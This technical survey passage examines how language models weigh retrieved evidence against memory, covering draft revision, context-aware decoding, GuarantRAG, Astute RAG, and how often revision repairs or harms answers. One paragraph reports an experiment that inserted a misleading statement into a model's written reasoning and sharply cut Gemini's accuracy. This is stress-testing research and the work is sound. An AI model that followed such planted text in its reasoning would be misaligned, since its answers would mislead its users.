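Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether models reject good corrections to their own writing. They collected 85 drafts that broke an instruction, such as one to include a certain word. For each draft, a program confirmed that a proposed edit fixed the problem without breaking anything else. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the original conversation, and a different model judged the same edit in a new one.

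The authoring models rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the other models rejected 20.4%. The margin of error for the difference ran from 12.9 points fewer rejections by the authoring models to 2.7 points more, so there was no sign that models defend their own drafts. But the other models varied greatly in strictness, which affects the comparison. The edits also had little to do with memory, since a model has no stored belief about whether its text should include a certain word. By contrast, it may have seen Chriss named as chief executive thousands of times. Guey and Bougault note that they did not test factual revision or the strongest models.

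Accepting a proposed correction is also easier than finding the mistake. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites a study of 14 open-weight models that often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors in text from another source. The failure rate averaged 64.5%. In a pipeline with retrieval, the comparison step has to detect a conflict before the editor can accept a correction.

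One response is to review the draft in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced it. Song tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. On F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, a fresh session scored 28.6%. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could be chance, and a second review there scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh session. The model had no reason to remember the planted errors as facts, and no condition used retrieval, so the test provides little evidence about whether a fresh session would overcome a strong memory.

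A different model might not share the false belief. In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song gave the same material to GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. GPT-5.4 did not score significantly higher than Claude in a fresh session, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer, scored no higher than Claude. The reviewers found partly different errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may come from using a better reviewer for this task rather than from combining different ones. Models trained on similar text can also share outdated facts, which a second model would need current evidence to correct.

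Hiding the draft from the checker addresses the objection more directly. For the PayPal question, a model call would receive the press release, the date and the question "Who is the chief executive?", but not the draft. If it returns "Lores", another call or a simple program can compare that name with "Chriss" in the draft and request an edit. The Chain-of-Verification results support this arrangement, but only for checks made from memory.

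Most of the systems with retrieval let the checker see the claim. RARR's comparison step reads the whole draft, and RAC's labeling step reads the individual facts. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) puts the draft beside the evidence in a prompt and asks for separate scores for support and conflict. Seeing the claim can help the checker find a relevant passage in a long document, and it lets the checker judge details that a question would leave out. Without the draft, the checker depends on the question. In the breathing example, it would have answered "about every two hours" with no indication that the draft was about sleep.

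None of these experiments compares a checker that sees the draft with one that doesn't, given the same retrieved evidence. Such a test would need some questions where the model's memory is wrong and the evidence is right, and others where the reverse is true. A checker without the draft could correct more outdated answers, but it would have no correct draft to compare with a misleading page.

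## Answering with and without the evidence, then combining the results

Instead of revising a draft, a pipeline can produce one answer from memory and another from the evidence, then combine them by an explicit rule. It can then measure any disagreement between the two answers, which isn't possible when a model integrates memory and evidence in a single pass.

### Amplifying what the evidence changes

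Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, combines the two one token at a time. A program runs the same model on two prompts, one with the evidence and one without it. Both runs continue from the same answer text so far, and each gives every possible next token a logit, or score. The program then computes

score = (1 + a) × logit with evidence − a × logit without evidence

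and chooses the next token from these scores. The number a sets the strength of the adjustment, and a = 0 gives ordinary generation. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for knowledge conflicts.

Suppose a page names a new chief executive, the model remembers the old one, and a is 0.5:

| Answer | Logit with evidence | Logit without evidence | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0 = 3.0 |
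| Old | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.8 |

The evidence moves the new answer's score from 3.0 behind the old answer's to 0.2 behind, a shift of 2.8. The rule adds half of that shift again, which puts the new answer 1.2 ahead. If these are the only two options, the new answer's probability rises from 45% with ordinary generation to 77% with the combined scores.

The formula does not depend on whether the evidence is true. Suppose the model correctly remembers Lores, but the search returns an old article naming Chriss. With the same logits, ordinary generation would narrowly choose Lores, while context-aware decoding would choose Chriss.

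Shi and colleagues tested the method on early models that often ignored their context. For example, when given a passage listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, LLaMA still answered that Argentina had won two World Cups. On the altered passages from Longpre and colleagues, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary generation and 37.7% with the new method. Its accuracy on the original passages also rose, from 23.8% to 34.0%.

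The largest FLAN-T5 model, whose training had included these questions, already used the passages well. Its score on altered passages rose from 73.0% to 77.1%, but its accuracy on the original ones fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

### Correct answers that the contrast breaks

Newer models show the same trade-off. Lee, Park and Lim (2026) tested six open-weight models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters in *Two Views, Two Strengths*. The table's first column covers passages with a swapped name, and the second covers multiple-choice questions whose passages support an option that is false in reality. In both, a model scores by following the passage. The last column averages three sets of ordinary passages.

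| Method | Swapped names | False option | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 56.9 | 63.6 | 74.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 62.4 | 73.7 | 72.6 |
| Two separate contrasts | 64.9 | 70.0 | 75.5 |

Context-aware decoding gained 10.1 points in the second column because the models chose the false option more often. On ordinary passages, it gave wrong answers to 7.1% of the questions that ordinary sampling got right.

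Those losses come from the subtraction. When a model can answer correctly without the passage, the correct answer already has a high logit, so the rule subtracts more from it than from less likely words in the passage. For example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked who plays Zooey in *I Love You, Man* and given a passage that listed "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". It answered correctly with ordinary sampling but answered "Zooey Rice" with context-aware decoding.

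The last row of the table shows Lee, Park and Lim's own method. It compares the full prompt with two altered versions, one that tells the model to ignore the passage and one that contains an unrelated passage, and weights each comparison separately. The method avoided the loss on ordinary passages but took 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling. It also made the models follow false passages more often, and the researchers advise checking retrieved passages before using the method.

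Other versions adjust the strength at each token. AdaCAD, as described in *CoCoA* (2025), bases the strength on how far the two predictions differ. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) points out that the existing methods all push toward the context, and proposes a more general rule. For questions about images, *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) found that a contrast of fixed strength did much worse as the search results got worse.

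*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) mostly replaces blending with a choice. For each token, the program compares the model's predictions with and without the evidence. If they are similar and the prediction without evidence has a clear top token, the program uses that prediction. Otherwise, it uses the prediction with evidence if that one has a clear top token, and blends the two if not. Blending decided only 1% to 2% of tokens, and removing it made almost no difference in a small test.

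However, this program relies on the model's memory only when the evidence changes the prediction little. When a page strongly contradicts what the model remembers, the two predictions differ, and the program follows the page. On 100 questions with a misleading passage, Llama-3.1-8B was right 50% of the time without the passage, 29% with it, and 31% when the program chose.

All these methods need the model's token scores. Tao and Agrawal could not run them on GPT-5-mini or GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's service did not expose those scores.

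### Two complete answers in GuarantRAG

Zhao and colleagues built a system called GuarantRAG that writes out both answers before combining them. It has four stages:

1. A small model decides whether the question needs a search. If not, the main model answers directly.
2. The main model writes a closed-book answer, the Inner-Answer. Its facts may be wrong, but the designers want its reasoning and structure.
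3. A specially trained copy of the model reads the retrieved documents and writes a second answer, the Refer-Answer.
4. The main model writes the final answer while a program adds information from the Refer-Answer at each token.

For the PayPal question, the Inner-Answer might name Chriss and the Refer-Answer might state that Lores took over on 1 March.

The copy in stage 3 learns through direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to prefer one over the other. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

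L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

- x is the question together with the retrieved documents.
- y⁺ is the preferred response, which contains the content of the documents.
- y⁻ is the rejected response, the Inner-Answer.
- π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π₀ is the probability from a fixed reference model.
- β sets how strongly differences from the reference model count.
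- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

If the two models start out identical, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.22.

Zhao and colleagues add two penalties to this loss. One applies when the Refer-Answer is longer than the Inner-Answer. The other, which they call a factual relevance constraint, applies when the Refer-Answer's meaning is far from the question's. This constraint doesn't compare the answer with the documents, so it cannot detect a false statement.

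For the last stage, another model splits the Refer-Answer into segments that each contain one fact. At every token, the program finds the segment most similar to the sentence in progress and adds it to the main model's hidden state:

h̃ = h + γv

P(next token) = softmax(W h̃)

Here h is the hidden state, v is a vector that represents the chosen segment, γ sets how strongly v is added, and h̃ is the result. As usual, the matrix W converts the hidden state to logits, and softmax converts the logits to probabilities. When the answer reaches "PayPal's chief executive is", the segment about Lores should raise the logit for that name.

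This rule adds the most similar segment at every step, whether or not the segment is true. Zhao and colleagues describe the system as substituting facts when the two answers diverge, but the equation has no explicit test for disagreement, so it adds the segment even when the answers agree. Unlike context-aware decoding, it does not subtract a closed-book prediction.

### GuarantRAG's results

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The score averages five measures of similarity to reference answers over five question sets. P-RAG was the best of the seven other advanced retrieval methods compared.

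| Method | Average score | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 54.8 | 38.2 |
| Standard retrieval | 60.0 | 32.6 |
| P-RAG | 69.0 | 22.9 |
| GuarantRAG | 74.0 | 15.7 |

The average of 74.0 is wrong. The five scores behind it average 73.0, which still puts GuarantRAG about four points ahead of P-RAG. The discrepancy is larger for the 14-billion-parameter model in reasoning mode, whose score with the same search method is 76.7, 75.2 or 74.2 depending on the table, so differences of a point or two mean little.

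The hallucination rate is the share of claims that contradict the reference documents or do not appear in them. It therefore counts true facts from the model's memory if the documents leave them out, but not false statements copied from the documents. A system trained to prefer documents over memory should do well on this measure even when its memory is right.

Zhao and colleagues tested training alone and fusion alone with Qwen3-14B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The table shows the percentage of the model's answers that exactly matched the reference answers.

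| Training | Ordinary generation | Token-level fusion |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.5 | 37.1 |
| Preference training | 38.2 | 40.7 |

Preference training alone, with the model answering in a single pass, produced 3.7 of the 6.2 points gained, so more than half of the improvement on this test did not require combining two answers. Fusion alone produced 2.6 points.

Another ablation, averaged over all the measures, suggests the opposite. The full system scored 74.2 and standard retrieval scored 62.1. Without preference training, the system scored 70.5, which keeps about two thirds of the gain. It scored 68.9 without fusion and 66.8 without the length penalty, so preference training without that penalty may be worse than no preference training.

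A simpler way to combine the answers is to put both in a prompt and ask the model for the best combination. With Qwen3-8B on three of the datasets, this scored 67.6, compared with 58.6 for standard retrieval and 71.7 for token-level fusion. Most of fusion's gain over standard retrieval thus came from having the two answers. The prompt also needed no access to hidden states.

None of these comparisons fully separates the effect of splitting the work from the effect of extra training. The fusion component was also trained on about 50,000 synthetic question-answer pairs, so even the version without preference training may have had an advantage over standard retrieval. A fairer baseline would train a single-pass model on the same data for the same amount of time.

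The test of the first stage is hard to believe. The system averaged 75.9 when it ran searches for a random half of the questions, and 76.7 when the small model decided which questions needed one. The three main models scored at most 59.5 without retrieval. If the system scored about that on the questions it answered without searching, it must have averaged at least 92 on the rest, far above its results elsewhere.

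The training also rejects every Inner-Answer in its pairs, including some that Zhao and colleagues acknowledge are correct. They argue that this only teaches the copy to distinguish the two kinds of answer, since the original model writes the final text. But that text includes facts from the Refer-Answer, and they do not report how often a correct Inner-Answer became a wrong final answer. The system kept 90.3% of its performance when half of the documents were irrelevant, but an irrelevant document is easier to ignore than one that gives a plausible wrong answer.

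### What the 67.3% failure rate counts

Zhao and colleagues motivate the system with a test in which GPT-4o answered 500 questions, each with five Wikipedia documents. They claim that 67.3% of the responses showed failures to integrate the evidence. They chose questions that might challenge the model's memory, so the rate does not describe ordinary use.

A response counted as a failure if it left out key information from the documents, contradicted them, mixed up facts from several of them, or prioritized less relevant material. Omissions made up 42.8% of the failures. Contradictions made up 24.3% of the failures, or about 16% of all responses. An omission can be harmless, because a correct answer doesn't have to repeat every important fact in five documents. The same responses scored 81.5% for factual accuracy.

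The study also varied how much weight the documents had by mixing the model's predictions with the documents and without them (closed-book). The rate rose only slightly, from the 67.3% with full weight on the documents to 71.4% with 80% of the weight on the closed-book prediction. If memory overriding the evidence caused most of these failures, giving memory so much more weight should have raised the rate more.

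This figure covers almost any shortcoming in how a response used its documents, so it is not comparable with the few percent of stale answers that Walters and colleagues found.

### Combining the answers by prompt

Some methods need neither training nor access to the model's internals. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, used prompts for three steps:

1. Before seeing the documents, the model writes a short passage from memory, or declines if it has nothing reliable to add.
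2. The model reads this passage with the retrieved ones, each labeled by source, and groups those that agree. It sets aside irrelevant passages.
3. The model proposes an answer for each group, compares how reliable they are, and picks one.

In one example, the question was who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's own passage named Zachary Levi, and one retrieved document seemed to support that answer, but four others named Jason Lee. The model gave Lee a confidence of 95% and Levi 25%, and correctly answered Lee.

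The researchers tested about 1,000 questions with ten Google results each, using models that are now old. Figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral-Large | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 54.5 | 51.3 | 51.1 | 40.2 |
| Standard retrieval | 55.5 | 53.7 | 54.7 | 48.3 |
| Memory passage added, no grouping | 53.6 | 54.7 | 52.7 | 48.7 |
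| Switching between memory and retrieval | 58.1 | 57.6 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| Astute RAG | 61.7 | 59.2 | 59.9 | 51.3 |

Adding a passage from the model's memory without comparing it with the others helped little or made results worse, so the comparison seems to matter. The comparison helped Mistral-Nemo, the smallest model, no more than switching did. Wang and colleagues note that the method needs a model that reasons and follows instructions well.

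Claude's answers from memory and from retrieval conflicted on 19.2% of the questions, with exactly one of the two answers correct. Memory was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and retrieval in 52.6%. Astute RAG chose the correct answer in about 80% of them. Compared with always trusting retrieval, that should add about 5 points to overall accuracy, which is most of the 6.2 points it gained.

Because memory and retrieval are right almost equally often on these conflicts, a model that followed both good and bad evidence 10 percentage points more often would gain only about half a point of accuracy on them, by the earlier formula. Preference pairs that always rejected the answer from memory would reject the right answer nearly half the time. Retrieval should be right much more often when facts have changed since training, as in the PayPal case, but these question sets were not designed to test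 that.

In its basic form, Astute RAG groups the information and chooses the final answer in one call, so the model's stated reasons may not determine its choice. Chen and colleagues tested whether such reasons affect the answer, using their own prompt that has the model compare the two answers in writing. They inserted into the written reasoning a statement that there was no conflict and that the model would trust the context. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on altered contexts fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, but the accuracy of three Claude models barely changed. The inserted text was partly an instruction, so Gemini may have followed it rather than relied on the comparison.

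Their prompt also lowered Gemini's accuracy when the evidence was good, from 84.9% with standard retrieval to 67.2% on unaltered contexts. It raised accuracy by 15.1 points on altered contexts, so it would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of contexts were altered. Astute RAG, by contrast, beat standard retrieval whether the search results were good or poor. One difference is that its model writes from memory before it sees any documents, whereas Chen and colleagues' model already has the context when it gives its own answer.

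A program can also choose the final answer from two finished ones. Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026) found in *Return or Revise?* that choosing between a closed-book draft and a separate answer written with retrieval scored about two points higher for Llama and four points higher for OLMo than choosing between the draft and its revision.

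## How often revision repairs answers and how often it harms them

A step that can turn a wrong answer into a right one can also do the reverse. If we grade each draft and its revision, every question falls into one of four groups:

- **Preserved.** Both the draft and the revision are right.
- **Repaired.** The draft is wrong and the revision is right.
- **Harmed.** The draft is right and the revision is wrong.
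- **Still wrong.** Both are wrong.

Only repairs and harms change the accuracy. With both measured as shares of all questions,

accuracy after revision = accuracy of the drafts + repairs − harms

An average gain in accuracy doesn't show how often revision repairs answers and how often it harms them. Suppose two systems each raise accuracy by 3 points through revision. One repairs 3% of drafts and harms none, so it should revise every draft. The other repairs 13% and harms 10%, so it could gain up to 10 more points if it could spot harmful revisions in advance and skip them.

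Readers often can't tell from published averages how many answers revision repaired and how many it harmed. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, re-examined a test in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems and the number correct fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 may have repaired nothing and harmed eight answers, or repaired all nine wrong answers and harmed 17 others.

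### Why good drafts are harder to improve

The effect of revision also depends on how many drafts are right to begin with. Let p be the share of drafts that are right, r the share of wrong drafts that revision repairs, and h the share of right drafts that it harms. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × r − p × h

Revision raises accuracy only if r, the share of wrong drafts it repairs, is greater than h × p / (1 − p), where h is the share of right drafts it harms and p is the share of drafts that are right. When 75% of drafts are right, r has to be more than three times h, and when 95% are right, more than 19 times h. At 95%, a reviser that harms over 5.3% of right drafts lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

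In one of Reitich's experiments, two open-weight models solved 500 arithmetic problems alone and then again with the other model's worked solution in the prompt. After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 repaired 32 answers and harmed 114, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Mistral repaired 263 and harmed 10 after seeing Llama's solutions, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

Revision can greatly improve a model's overall accuracy and still turn many right answers wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models revise their own answers without any new evidence. On a set of school mathematics problems, revision raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 17.4% to 43.0%. The model repaired 381 wrong answers but harmed 44 right ones, or 19.1% of those it had first got right. On yes-or-no reading questions, revision lowered accuracy for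 20 of the 28 models tested, and prompting them more forcefully to change their answers added more harms than repairs.

### Revision with retrieved evidence

Kashani Motlagh and colleagues counted how often a model repaired or harmed its draft answers when it revised them using retrieved passages. Llama 3.1 8B first answered 25,870 factual questions from memory. For each question, it then received its draft, five Wikipedia passages, and an instruction to keep the draft unless the evidence clearly supported a different answer. A larger Llama model graded the draft and revised answers against lists of accepted answers.

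The experiment used three ways of finding passages. Dense retrieval compares numerical representations of meaning, and keyword retrieval compares words. The third method used a ranking model to reorder the top 100 keyword results and kept the best five. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Retrieval | Draft right | Repaired | Harmed | Revision right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 47.38 | 9.32 | 3.05 | 53.65 |
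| Keyword | 47.38 | 10.58 | 3.33 | 54.63 |
| Keyword, reranked | 47.38 | 13.42 | 3.06 | 57.75 |

With dense retrieval, revision repaired 9.32% of answers and harmed 3.05%, which raised accuracy from 47.38% to 53.65%. Revision helped in every set-up. Better ranking led to more repairs, but reranking left the harm rate at about 3%.

In one harmful revision, the question was who Henry VIII's second wife was, and the model's draft correctly said Anne Boleyn. The top retrieved passage, which described a film about the king, also called her his second wife, but then mentioned his marriages to Jane Seymour and Anne of Cleves. The model changed its answer to Anne of Cleves.

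More often, the passages did not support the right answer. With dense retrieval, the model harmed 16.5% of right drafts when none of the five passages contained an accepted answer, and 2.7% when at least three did. In one case, the question was when the Golden State Warriors won their first championship. The draft correctly said 1947, but the passages were about the team's seasons from 2015 to 2018, and the model changed the year to 2015. This failure is the opposite of a stale answer and resembles the way models adopt corrupted tool results.

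The same counts help explain why reranking barely reduced harms. Reranking left 1,992 correct drafts without a supporting passage, compared with 2,666 for dense retrieval. But the model harmed 21.1% of these drafts with reranking and 16.5% with dense retrieval, perhaps because the reranked passages looked more relevant. This resulted in 421 harms with reranking and 439 with dense retrieval.

With dense retrieval, the model repaired 17.7% of wrong drafts and harmed 6.4% of right ones. At those rates, revision would stop helping once about 73% of drafts were right. But the rates vary with the questions. On TriviaQA, where 78.2% of drafts were right, the model repaired about a third of the wrong ones and harmed only 3.6% of the right ones, so accuracy still rose by 4.5 points. An operator therefore has to measure both rates on the questions the system will get.

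The exact harm rate is uncertain. One annotator graded a sample of 480 pairs without knowing which answer in each pair was the revision, and found repairs in 8.5% and harms in 5.7%. The automatic grader gave similar figures for the same pairs, so the higher harm rate in the sample than in the full test is not due to the grading.

### Predicting whether a revision will help

A program that could predict every harmful revision would keep the original draft in those cases and revise the rest. With dense retrieval, this would raise accuracy from 53.65% to 56.70%, a gain equal to the harm rate.

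Kashani Motlagh and colleagues trained a model to help decide whether to revise a draft. They generated drafts and revisions for about 135,000 other questions and graded both to find which revisions had repaired a draft and which had harmed one. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to estimate, from the question, the draft and the passages, how likely a revision is to repair the draft and how likely it is to harm it. The program revises only when the probability of repair exceeds the probability of harm by a margin chosen on separate data.

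This selector raised accuracy by 1.10 to 1.33 points over always revising, or 36% to 41% of the possible gain. With dense retrieval, it applied 96.0% of the revisions that repaired an answer and 46.4% of those that harmed one. This avoided about 1.63 points of harm and gave up about 0.37 points of repair, for a net gain of 1.26 points. Across the three set-ups, it applied 38% to 46% of the harmful revisions.

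Simpler signals for deciding when to revise did worse. Asking Llama whether its own draft was correct, and revising only the drafts it doubted, raised accuracy by at most 0.09 points over always revising. Using a fine-tuned model to predict only whether the draft was correct raised accuracy by 0.58 to 1.11 points. Predicting the effect of the revision added another 0.23 to 0.68 points, and only the result for dense retrieval was statistically significant.

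The selector depended heavily on the passages. Retraining it with passages from unrelated questions reduced its gain to between 0.18 and 0.25 points. A draft's chance of being wrong evidently isn't all that matters, because a revision can repair a wrong draft only if the passages help.

GPT-OSS-20B harmed only 1.2% to 1.6% of drafts, so there was less room for improvement. The selector raised its accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

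### Revision compared with a single pass

The comparisons so far are between each revision and a draft that the model wrote without evidence. A fairer baseline is an answer that the model writes in a single pass from the same five passages, without drafting first. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues ran this baseline for Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, another open-weight model. This tests decoupling unusually directly because the model, questions and passages stay the same.

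The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last two columns, a trained selector picks one of two answers for each question. Before the model writes the answer that uses evidence, the selector uses the question, the draft and the passages to predict which answer is more likely to be right.

| Model and retrieval | Draft | Single pass | Revision | Draft or revision | Draft or single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
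| Llama, dense | 47.38 | 49.12 | 53.65 | 55.03 | 57.08 |
| Llama, keyword | 47.38 | 50.51 | 54.63 | 56.39 | 58.33 |
| Llama, reranked | 47.38 | 55.85 | 57.75 | 59.04 | 61.14 |
| OLMo, dense | 29.17 | 41.57 | 40.64 | 43.54 | 47.52 |
| OLMo, keyword | 29.17 | 42.65 | 41.77 | 43.94 | 48.09 |
| OLMo, reranked | 29.17 | 49.59 | 47.39 | 48.82 | 53.41 |

Compared with answering in a single pass, drafting an answer and then revising it raised Llama's scores by 1.9 to 4.5 points and lowered OLMo's by 0.9 to 2.2 points. Reranking shifted the comparison toward single-pass answers for both models, which reduced Llama's gain from revision and increased OLMo's loss.

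A likely reason is that a draft gives the model something to fall back on when the passages are poor. On TriviaQA with dense retrieval, Llama scored 78.2% from memory, 77.2% when it answered in a single pass with the passages, and 82.7% with revision. The revised answers kept most of what Llama got right from memory. OLMo's drafts were right only 29% of the time, so there were fewer correct answers to keep.

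The prompts also differed. The single-pass prompt told the model to treat the evidence as authoritative when it clearly answered the question, while the revision prompt favored the draft. A more neutral revision prompt lowered Llama's accuracy by 0.3 to 0.9 points, but revision still outperformed the single pass. The researchers did not test a more cautious single-pass prompt, which might have narrowed the gap further.

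Choosing between the draft and the single-pass answer gave the best results, even for Llama, whose single-pass answers were less accurate overall than its revisions. A second answer is useful on questions the draft got wrong, and the single-pass answers were right on more of these than the revisions, which often repeated the draft.

A perfect choice between Llama's draft and its revision would have scored only 56.70%, 57.96% and 60.81% in the three set-ups, about the same as a trained selector choosing between the draft and the single-pass answer. Adding the revision as a third option did not significantly improve the selector's score. For Llama, the revision was the only right answer on 181 to 323 of the 25,870 questions, and the selector rarely identified those cases.

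Choosing between the draft and the single-pass answer also beat always using the single-pass answer, by 5.3 to 8.0 points for Llama and 3.8 to 6.0 points for OLMo. This supports decoupling, but the selector was trained on graded answers to about 135,000 questions and the single-pass model was not. Part of the gain may therefore come from the training, as with GuarantRAG.

All the answers were short, all the passages came from Wikipedia, and no question set was designed around facts that had changed since the model's training. On the PayPal question, the draft answer would be Chriss, and a selector trained on mostly settled facts might favor that answer too much.

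### Revising a draft or solving the problem again

A reviser may improve an answer without using the draft at all, simply by solving the problem again. To measure this, Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, compared four conditions:

- **Draft alone.** A weaker model answers the question.
- **Fresh answer.** A stronger model answers the same question with the same prompt and never sees the draft.
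- **Empty draft.** The stronger model gets a prompt to review an answer, but the answer is a placeholder in the right format with no useful content.
- **Real draft.** The stronger model gets the same review prompt with the weaker model's answer.

The total gain from revision is then the sum of three differences:

real − alone = (fresh − alone) + (empty − fresh) + (real − empty)

The first difference measures the effect of solving the problem again with a stronger model. The second measures the effect of the review format, and the third measures the effect of the draft's content.

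Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite drafted answers for GPT-5-mini in pair 1, and GPT-4o-mini drafted them for Gemini 3 Flash in pair 2. The tests were GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Draft alone | Fresh answer | Empty draft | Real draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
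| GPQA, pair 1 | 61.6 | 76.3 | 74.7 | 79.3 |
| GPQA, pair 2 | 33.3 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 87.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, pair 1 | 12.6 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 20.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, pair 2 | 11.3 | 41.7 | 39.9 | 37.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, pair 1 | 50.6 | 61.1 | 87.0 | 83.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, pair 2 | 28.5 | 43.1 | 86.0 | 78.1 |

On GPQA, pair 2 went from 66 right answers to 173, a gain of 107. Solving the questions again added 112 right answers, the review format added one, and the content of the drafts removed six. The stronger model did slightly better without the drafts, so the gain is not evidence that it corrected their errors. On both multiple-choice sets, neither the format nor the content had a statistically significant effect.

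On programming tasks, by contrast, an empty draft raised the stronger model's accuracy by 25.9 points in pair 1 and 42.9 in pair 2, and replacing it with a real draft lowered accuracy by 3.1 and 7.9 points. Ning and colleagues suggest that an empty program leads the model to write a complete, working submission, whereas a weak draft leads it to keep poor choices about how the code reads its input or is organized. But some of the gain from the empty draft may come from the review prompt, which included an instruction to look carefully for errors that the prompt for a fresh answer lacked.

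On Humanity's Last Exam, the reviewer in pair 1 repaired 71 wrong drafts and harmed 37 of the 57 correct ones. Many of those 57 were probably lucky guesses, since the drafting model was right only 12.6% of the time.

When the researchers swapped the roles, the weaker reviewer usually did better with the stronger model's drafts than alone, but its revisions still damaged good answers. Gemini 3 Flash got 89.9% of GPQA questions right, and GPT-4o-mini's revisions of its answers lowered the score to 57.6%. GPT-4o-mini scored only 34.3% alone, but returning the drafts unrevised would have scored 32.3 points higher than revising them. On programming problems, however, weaker reviewers improved the stronger model's drafts by 5.1 and 7.9 points.

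None of these tests involved retrieval, so the reviewer had only the draft and its own knowledge. The single pass in Kashani Motlagh and colleagues' study is like the fresh answer here, except that the model also reads evidence. They did not test an empty draft, so their gains cannot be split into the same three parts.

### A second pass that searches again

A second pass can help more when it brings in evidence that the first one lacked. *CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026) tested this with newer models. The model drafts a short answer from up to five web search snippets. The program then runs two or three more searches, at least one of which includes the draft answer, and the model decides whether to keep or revise the draft. Fixed rules reject a revision if, for example, its wording does not appear in the evidence the model cites.

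On 4,326 short factual questions, this raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 63.7% to 67.7% and that of GPT-5 from 67.3% to 73.1%. Claude's revisions corrected 180 wrong answers and made only eight correct answers wrong. In one of the corrected answers, the draft had named Collin Roesler as the 2018 winner of an oceanography award. A search that included this name found a list of winners with Annick Bricaud for that year. In one of the eight harmful revisions, the model relied on an unreliable timeline and changed the date of Manny Pacquiao's wedding from 1999 to 2000.

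The baseline already used retrieval in a single pass, so this is better evidence for revision than a comparison with closed-book drafts. But the second pass could use up to 20 snippets, while the first could use only five. Huang and Deng did not test a single pass with all the snippets, so the gain may come from the extra evidence rather than from revision.

It is also unclear which parts of the system matter. On 300 HotpotQA questions with supporting documents fixed in advance, Claude scored 76.0% with the full system and 74.7% when it only reconsidered its answer. GPT-5 scored 71.7% with the full system and 72.0% when it only reconsidered. These differences are too small to favor either method.

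### When a second pass is worth the cost

These results suggest that a second pass is worth trying when the first answer is often wrong and the second pass adds new evidence or uses a more capable model. However, the more capable model may do just as well by answering the question itself, at least on multiple-choice questions. If the evidence is good and the model's memory is poor, as with OLMo, a single pass takes less computation and is more accurate than drafting and revising.

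A single pass with retrieval takes one model call, and the two revision systems with retrieval take two. For Llama with dense retrieval, the extra call raised accuracy by 4.5 points over the single pass, or one more right answer for every 22 questions. With reranking, the gain was one for every 53 questions. CounterRefine gained one for about every 25 questions with Claude and every 17 with GPT-5, but it also ran two or three extra searches per question.

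Skipping revisions does not necessarily save much computation. The selector that Kashani Motlagh and colleagues trained is as large as the reviser and has to read the same passages, and the revised answer is only a few words long. The selector's main benefit is avoiding harmful revisions. A selector would save more computation in a system where each revision is long or requires further searches.

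Zhang gives a formula for weighing these costs:

value of revising = repairs − λ × harms − η × cost

Here λ is how bad a harm is compared with how good a repair is, and η converts computation into the same units. Zhang's experiments used λ = 1 and η = 0, which counts only accuracy. With η = 0, always revising Llama's drafts with dense retrieval is worthwhile as long as λ is at most about 3. For Claude in CounterRefine, the limit is 22.5.

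Extra searches can take more model calls than an extra revision. In *RASER*, Li, Yan and Käfer (2026) studied questions that require linking several facts. One method answered from a single search, asked the model which intermediate name was missing, searched for it, and answered again. This took three model calls and about three times as many tokens as the first answer alone. Another method searched in up to three rounds and took five to seven calls.

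Choosing the best resource-intensive method for each question clearly improved the answer on only 14% of questions for GPT-OSS-120B and 38% for Llama 3.1 8B. These shares are optimistic because they assume the system knows which method will work. Many of the other questions already had a right answer, and for some, no method produced one.

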